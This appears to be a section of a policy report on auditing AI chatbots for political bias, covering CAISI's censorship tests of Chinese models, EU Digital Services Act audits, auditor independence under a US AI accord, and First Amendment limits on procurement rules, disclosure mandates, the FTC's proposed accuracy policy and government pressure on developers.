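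CAISI published its first large comparison, of three DeepSeek models and four American ones, in the fall of 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* names censorship as a possible risk to developers, consumers and national security. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reported that the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Party narratives four times as often as the American models. The ratio alone doesn't show how common the problem is, because the American models' rate could be very low.

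In a later test, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An auditor who tested it only in English would have largely missed the censorship.

These tests are easier to defend than a test for partisan slant, because many of the narratives are factual claims testers can check. The method doesn't work as well for arguments about taxes or abortion. CAISI also used American models as the baseline, so its results can't show whether those models are slanted.

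Chinese officials check whether a model departs from the state's line, while CAISI tests whether it repeats that line. Chinese officials can also keep a model off the market. CAISI can't, but its findings serve as a warning to buyers.

The US government has moved a little closer to testing American models before release, for security reasons. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements in May under which the government would test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that in August the White House settled on a framework for vetting models but decided not to publish it. Companies can choose whether to take part. If officials added political questions to the framework, it would have the same problem as GSA's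 secret benchmarks.

### Auditors that platforms pay

The EU has the most experience with compulsory outside audits of companies that shape public debate. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including harm to civic discourse and elections, and take steps to reduce those risks. They must also have an independent auditor check their compliance at least once a year. The company commissions and pays for the audit (Zornetta 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*), but the auditor must meet rules on conflicts of interest, technical expertise and how long it may serve the same client.

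The published results look worse for platforms as a whole than for separate obligations, because one failed obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* reported that the companies complied with more than 85% of the requirements on average. In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 platforms received negative overall opinions and only one a fully positive one, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. KPMG (2026), itself one of the main auditors, counted opinions on separate obligations and calculated that the negative share fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds. An overall pass or fail therefore gives little information about any particular problem, and the same would be true of a political bias audit that reported a single verdict.

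Auditors have been least thorough in examining how platforms manage systemic risks, the duty closest to political bias. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed the first 19 DSA audits, 17 of them by EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process and linked each systemic risk to some countermeasure. They had no settled benchmarks for whether the countermeasures worked, so the platforms largely set the standards for judging themselves. An auditor using this method on a chatbot could confirm that the developer has a policy on political bias and follows it, without finding out whether the chatbot is politically biased.

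One auditor, FTI Consulting, was tougher and gave X negative opinions on its handling of systemic risks, the only such opinions in the first round. It found gaps in how X had assessed its recommendation and moderation systems, and X could not produce an assessment it claimed to have made. X declined to carry out the recommendations, arguing that the European Commission was still investigating whether it had met the same duties and might reach a different view. X hired another firm, BDO, for the next round.

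BDO followed an industry guideline under which auditors give no conclusion on a duty that the Commission is investigating. Auditors had also withheld conclusions for this reason on four other platforms in the first round. They say the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen, which is a reasonable concern. But Albert points out that this leaves audits without conclusions in the cases where a second opinion would be most useful. X had a legal right to change auditors, and other EU rules even require companies to rotate them. But if a client can replace a critical auditor with one that will predictably give no conclusion, the next auditor will see that criticism can lose it the client.

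The DSA now partly covers chatbots. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) called a first for an AI chatbot. The duties begin in January 2027, so no audit exists yet. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the designation is based on the 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's web search. It is unclear whether it also covers conversations in which the model answers without searching, but Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that it might if the chat function counts as a "related system" of the search service.

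The DSA can also apply to Grok through X, which is already on the list. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reported that the Commission had indicated a large model could fall under the DSA if its owner built it into a listed service. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok, mainly because users had been generating sexualized images of real people. If X's auditor follows the industry guideline, it may say nothing about Grok's risks while that investigation lasts.

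American officials object to the whole arrangement. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee argued in a July 2025 report that platforms tend to apply one set of content rules worldwide, so European demands restrict what Americans can say. The argument partly applies to LLMs. A developer can write a separate system prompt for Europe, but a change made in post-training usually goes to every user.

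The Commission replies that the DSA protects free expression. In its report on systemic risks, it warned that platforms themselves can harm public debate by removing too much content. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* considered this emphasis a tactical response to the American criticism. Both sides have a point, but they are mostly arguing about the vague duty to reduce risks to civic discourse. The audits themselves have focused too much on procedure to cause much censorship.

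### What makes an auditor independent?

In the United States, outside auditing has so far made progress on safety. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord committing them to internal controls and outside assessments. Trump called it "morally binding," but Duball found no enforcement mechanism in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, though there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

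The dated commitments cover safety teams, technical controls and board reviews, but not political bias. Of the American proposals for outside audits discussed here, only Blackburn's draft mentions political bias. The auditors hired under the accord may well get the access needed for a bias audit, but nobody has asked them to do one.

The accord also doesn't settle most of the questions that determine whether an auditor is independent, beginning with who chooses and pays the auditor. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, complained that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls, accepts a narrow scope and then issues a favorable report. The DSA has rules against conflicts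 of interest, but X could still replace the auditor that criticized it. Appointing auditors for a fixed term of several years would make that harder. Having developers pay into a fund and a public body assign the auditors would also help, but an administration could then assign auditors who share its politics. For audits of political bias, that risk may be worse than the risk that auditors favor the companies that pay them.

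Trump suggested another approach when he said the companies would be "policing each other," as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. AI companies already test each other's models for political bias, and Anthropic published results in which Google's and xAI's models scored better than its own. These companies have the skill to run audits, and they don't work for the company they are testing. But they benefit from choosing tests on which they do well, so their results are useful mainly when they publish the questions.

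Who sets the standard can matter more than who applies it. An independent firm that applies a partisan definition of neutrality will still produce a partisan result. Without any definition, auditors drift toward checking paperwork, as they did in Europe. Better procedures alone won't solve this. The Center for Democracy & Technology supports outside assessment in principle because it can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of views, but its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

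Publication is the easiest safeguard, but most existing systems do it badly. EU platforms publish their audit reports, but researchers have struggled to work out the auditors' methods and evidence from them. The European Ombudsman also ruled that the Commission committed maladministration by refusing a journalist's request for X's risk assessment without examining the document individually, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. Under the White House accord, findings go to a committee of the company's own board. Publishing a political bias audit would let people who distrust the auditor rerun the questions and reach their own conclusions. The auditor could hold back some questions until the test is over, then release them.

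## Would a requirement violate free speech or let government steer models?

A law that makes developers publish audit results makes them speak, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. The limit is loosest when the government chooses which models to buy, and strictest when it punishes a private company because a model's answers are slanted. A law that only requires audits and published results falls somewhere in between. Officials can also pressure companies without passing a law. The Constitution forbids this if the pressure amounts to coercion, but coercion is often hard to prove.

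### Are a model's answers protected speech?

An LLM has no constitutional rights, but its developer and its users do, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether those rights cover what a model writes. The closest precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social networks remove and rank posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that a platform makes editorial choices, much as a newspaper does, when it selects and ranks other people's posts under its own rules.

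Post-training involves similar choices, since someone has to decide which answers the model should learn to prefer. The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that nobody can build a useful model without such choices, so there is no unaltered, neutral version for a regulator to restore. They add that users have their own right to receive information, whatever its source.

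The main counterargument is that nobody at the company chooses, or even foresees, a particular answer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a version of this in *Moody* by asking whether a platform still expresses anything if it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. In May 2025, in a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. The parties later settled, so the question never reached an appeals court.

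Advocates of audits most want to stop the political lean that a company builds into a model on purpose, but that lean also has the strongest claim to free speech protection because it expresses the company's own view. A lean that a model picked up by accident from its training text has a weaker claim, and the federal rules mostly don't address it.

### When the government is the buyer

The government may generally decide what speech it pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let it fund family planning programs on the condition that they not counsel patients about abortion, partly because the clinics could still do so in a separate program. The Court limited this power in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had required groups that received federal money for fighting HIV abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution.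 The Court struck down the condition because it also governed what the groups said outside the work Congress was paying for.

Under these cases, an agency may require an even-handed chatbot for its staff, as Executive Order 14319 does, but it probably could not refuse to deal with a company because the company's public chatbot defends affirmative action. It is easy to regulate the agency's chatbot without affecting the public one when a vendor can comply with a separate system prompt for the agency. This is harder when compliance requires post-training, because the vendor must then maintain two models or let the government's standard shape the one everybody uses. Even so, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys.

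Democrats mainly object to the order's effect on everybody else. In July 2025, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to the heads of the leading AI companies and urged them to resist the order, which he considered unconstitutional. He argued that federal contracts are valuable enough to make companies avoid any answer that might upset the administration. The administration's response is in the order, which governs only purchases and tells agencies to hesitate before regulating private models. Those limits would probably defeat a challenge to the order as written, but they don't address Markey's point about incentives. The response also became less convincing a year later, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed to apply similar ideas to the private market.

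A government buyer also can't use its contracts to punish a supplier for its opinions. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from this kind of retaliation. The case began when a Kansas county ended its contract with a trash hauler who had criticized the commissioners.

A federal judge has applied this principle to an AI developer. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its products, and the department labeled it a supply chain risk. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against these measures. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing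 the government's contracting position. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different statute while it considered a separate challenge.

Lin's ruling is preliminary and protects what the company said about its contract. She did not have to decide whether Claude's answers are speech. But if an agency dropped a vendor over a secret bias test soon after the vendor criticized the president, the vendor could make much the same argument.

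### Requiring audits and published results

Governments can require some disclosures from businesses. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe litigation costs. A state may require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and doesn't burden the company too much.

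Two later cases limited the government's power to require disclosures. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) was about a California law that made licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice was not about the centers' own services and abortion is a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court reviewed a California requirement that large social networks report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found that the requirement probably forced companies to take positions on contested questions, and California later agreed not to enforce it.

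An audit law would raise both kinds of issue. Suppose a law made a developer report that its model refused 12% of the conservative requests on a published list and 5% of the liberal ones. These are facts about the company's product, and *Zauderer* might cover them. A required statement that the model "is biased against conservatives" would be much harder to defend. In 2015 a federal appeals court objected to making a company publicly condemn itself, and struck down a rule that made some manufacturers state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free,'" meaning free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo.

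But even refusal rates depend on who wrote the questions. A law that prescribed the questions would build in a view of what counts as neutral and make companies publish the results. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think required benchmarks would probably raise First Amendment problems today, because many benchmarks don't reliably measure what they are supposed to. They are more hopeful about rules requiring disclosure of training data sources or system prompts. A system prompt already exists, so publishing it doesn't require a developer to take a new position. They also cite a study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts.

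According to an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, laws on training data are easier to defend when they require facts, such as the sources, than when they require "assessments of possible bias." Consistent with this view, a federal judge in March 2026 rejected xAI's request to block a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data.

A court might strike down an audit requirement even if the results were confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the court that had ruled for X also blocked a California requirement that websites assess how far they exposed children to harmful material, even though the reports went only to the state. Confidentiality would also remove the main safeguard against a partisan auditor. Senator Blackburn's draft would probably be easiest to defend if it made developers publish their instructions and the raw results of tests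 they had chosen themselves, without requiring a verdict, though that would be little more than a self-audit.

### Punishing slanted answers

No federal law punishes a private company because its chatbot leans left or right, but the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) comes close. The agency's two commissioners, both Republicans, voted in July to seek public comment on it. As of December 2026, the FTC has not announced a final version. Even a final statement would only explain how the agency interprets the law. To punish a company, the FTC would still have to bring a case under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

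According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best output they can. Consumers therefore reasonably expect accurate answers and have no reason to expect answers "distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives." Under this reasoning, a company that secretly steers its model toward such an objective is likely to mislead them. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to adjust factual answers to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices."

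Under this theory, errors that come from the technology, such as invented facts, are not deceptive in themselves, but a company is not allowed to misstate how often they happen. A company may also steer its model if it discloses this prominently enough to change what people expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough.

The statement also targets the states. Complying with a state law would not excuse hidden steering, and the FTC (2026) said in its announcement that Colorado's AI act "appears to coerce companies" into altering outputs to serve the state's ideology. The FTC argues that Section 5 overrides a state law that requires deception. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF reply that a policy statement can't override anything, and that Colorado's revised act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires documentation and notices, not false answers. They seem right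 about the law's text, but the FTC is worried about incentives. A developer that fears liability for a customer's discrimination may adjust its model more than the law requires.

CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias* reports that more than 300 comments arrived and that most commenters were critical. The critics included free-market and conservative groups that usually side with the administration against state regulation.

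Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare the policy to an agency announcing that newspapers promise the truth, that readers rely on the promise, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Courts would surely reject that. The groups also consider the statement one-sided, since its examples of hidden aims include "so-called 'equity,'" and think it amounts to viewpoint discrimination, which means treating speech worse because of the opinion it expresses. A future commission could use the same power against models that question climate science or vaccines.

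The technology policy think tank TechFreedom thinks the claim that a model is "truth-seeking" is too vague for anyone to prove false (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026, *Comments of TechFreedom*). It compares the claim to Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced," which activists asked the FTC to investigate in 2004. The agency's Republican chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because he saw no way to judge the slogan without judging the news. TechFreedom also found little evidence about what consumers expect. The FTC relied on a report that users checked facts in 8.7% of conversations with Claude, but people may skip checking because they are busy, not because they think the model is neutral.

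R Street, a free-market think tank, agrees with the FTC that Colorado went too far. But Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, argue that the FTC's own policy would make the same mistake. To enforce it, officials would have to decide whether a model's answers match its developer's stated ideology. Purnell and Thierer expect later administrations to use that power to promote their own views. They also think users can already find published tests of bias and choose another model, but published tests of the same model often disagree, which weakens this argument.

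The best reply to all of this is that the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to argue that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, not editorial judgment. America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, urged the FTC to adopt the statement in full, arguing that a reasonable person who sees a model advertised as useful and reliable would not expect "overwhelmingly liberal positions."

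One of TechFreedom's own examples shows how far this reply applies. In *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), the FTC sued the publisher of a book about reversing diabetes. The court would not judge the book's medical theories, but it did hold the publisher to two advertising claims. The ads said that the method had nothing to do with diet, although part of the book was about diet, and that science had proven it to work in 28 days, although nobody had tested it.

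The FTC could bring a similar case against an AI company without deciding which answers are true. If a developer advertised that it never instructs its chatbot to protect a politician, but the system prompt contained such an instruction, the prompt would prove the claim false. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company secretly designs a product to differ from what it tells customers. The February 2025 instruction for Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump is close to this example, but xAI had made only a vague promise of a "truth-seeking" model.

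The FTC's proposal goes well beyond such cases because it relies on an implied promise to give the best answer. Unless the agency has a prompt or internal documents revealing the steering, it would have to show that some other answer was better. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that officials may correct the mix of private speech because they consider it biased. A court would therefore probably uphold a case about a specific false claim and reject one about slant in general. If a developer chooses to advertise an audit score for even-handedness, the FTC can legitimately check that claim.

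### Pressure without a law

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) is the leading case on coercion by threat, often called jawboning. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, sent letters urging insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association. According to the association, she also privately told an insurer that she would overlook other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may criticize and persuade, but may not threaten a company with legal action to make it suppress someone's speech. In 2025, an appeals court ruled that Vullo was nevertheless immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

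A vague policy statement can work much like a regulator's letter. The FTC admits in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw." A company that can't tell where the line is has a reason to stay far from it, especially since an investigation is expensive even if no case follows. *Andrew Ferguson*, Techdirt's page of coverage of the FTC chairman, reports that in May 2026 a federal court found that the agency's investigation of a transgender health nonprofit violated the First Amendment. The FTC sued the nonprofit the next month.

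The critics suspect that enforcement would be politically biased. CyberScoop reported that the FTC's footnotes mention Anthropic more than half a dozen times, often as an example of ideological bias, and Grok once, for its advertising. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that the Defense Department gave xAI a $200 million contract shortly after Grok praised Hitler. The contract is weak evidence of favoritism, because the department gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contracts of up to the same amount that summer. The FTC's omission of the changes to Grok's instructions is stronger evidence, because those changes are the best-documented case of the conduct the FTC says it wants to stop.

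Missouri had already tried the consumer protection theory. In July 2025 its Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a conservative group asked chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism and some put Trump last. Bailey demanded internal records, suggested that the companies might have deceived consumers, and said they might lose their legal protection for content posted by others. Critics replied that such a ranking is an opinion, and noted that Microsoft had received a letter even though its chatbot had refused to rank anyone. Bailey left in September 2025 for a senior post at the FBI without suing any of the four companies over the rankings.

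The rankings were nearly worthless as evidence of bias because they came from a single question that asked for an opinion. But changing one answer about Trump is far easier and cheaper for a company than answering a demand for internal records, which takes time and legal fees even when the evidence is weak.

Republicans make a similar complaint about the Biden administration. In December 2024 the House Judiciary Committee, led by Jim Jordan of Ohio, published a report accusing the administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. In March 2025 Jordan asked 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for their communications with Biden officials about moderating AI content. He was concerned partly about voluntary commitments the White House obtained in 2023, in which companies promised, among other things, to study harmful bias and discrimination. Such a promise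 is not coercion by itself, and under *Vullo* the committee would need evidence of a threat. But companies that expect regulation may not feel free to refuse. Markey makes nearly the same argument about federal contracts.

The White House's March 2026 National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence asks Congress to bar the federal government from coercing technology providers to ban, compel or alter content for partisan or ideological reasons. It also says Americans should be able to seek redress when an agency tries to censor expression on AI platforms or dictate the information those platforms provide.

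Congress would have to decide whether such a law covers an agency that presents its demands as consumer protection. If it did, a developer could use the law to challenge the FTC's statement, which cites the framework for support. If it didn't, an administration of either party could keep pressing companies about their models' politics in the name of accuracy. The framework's ban concerns the federal government, so a state attorney general could still do what Bailey did.
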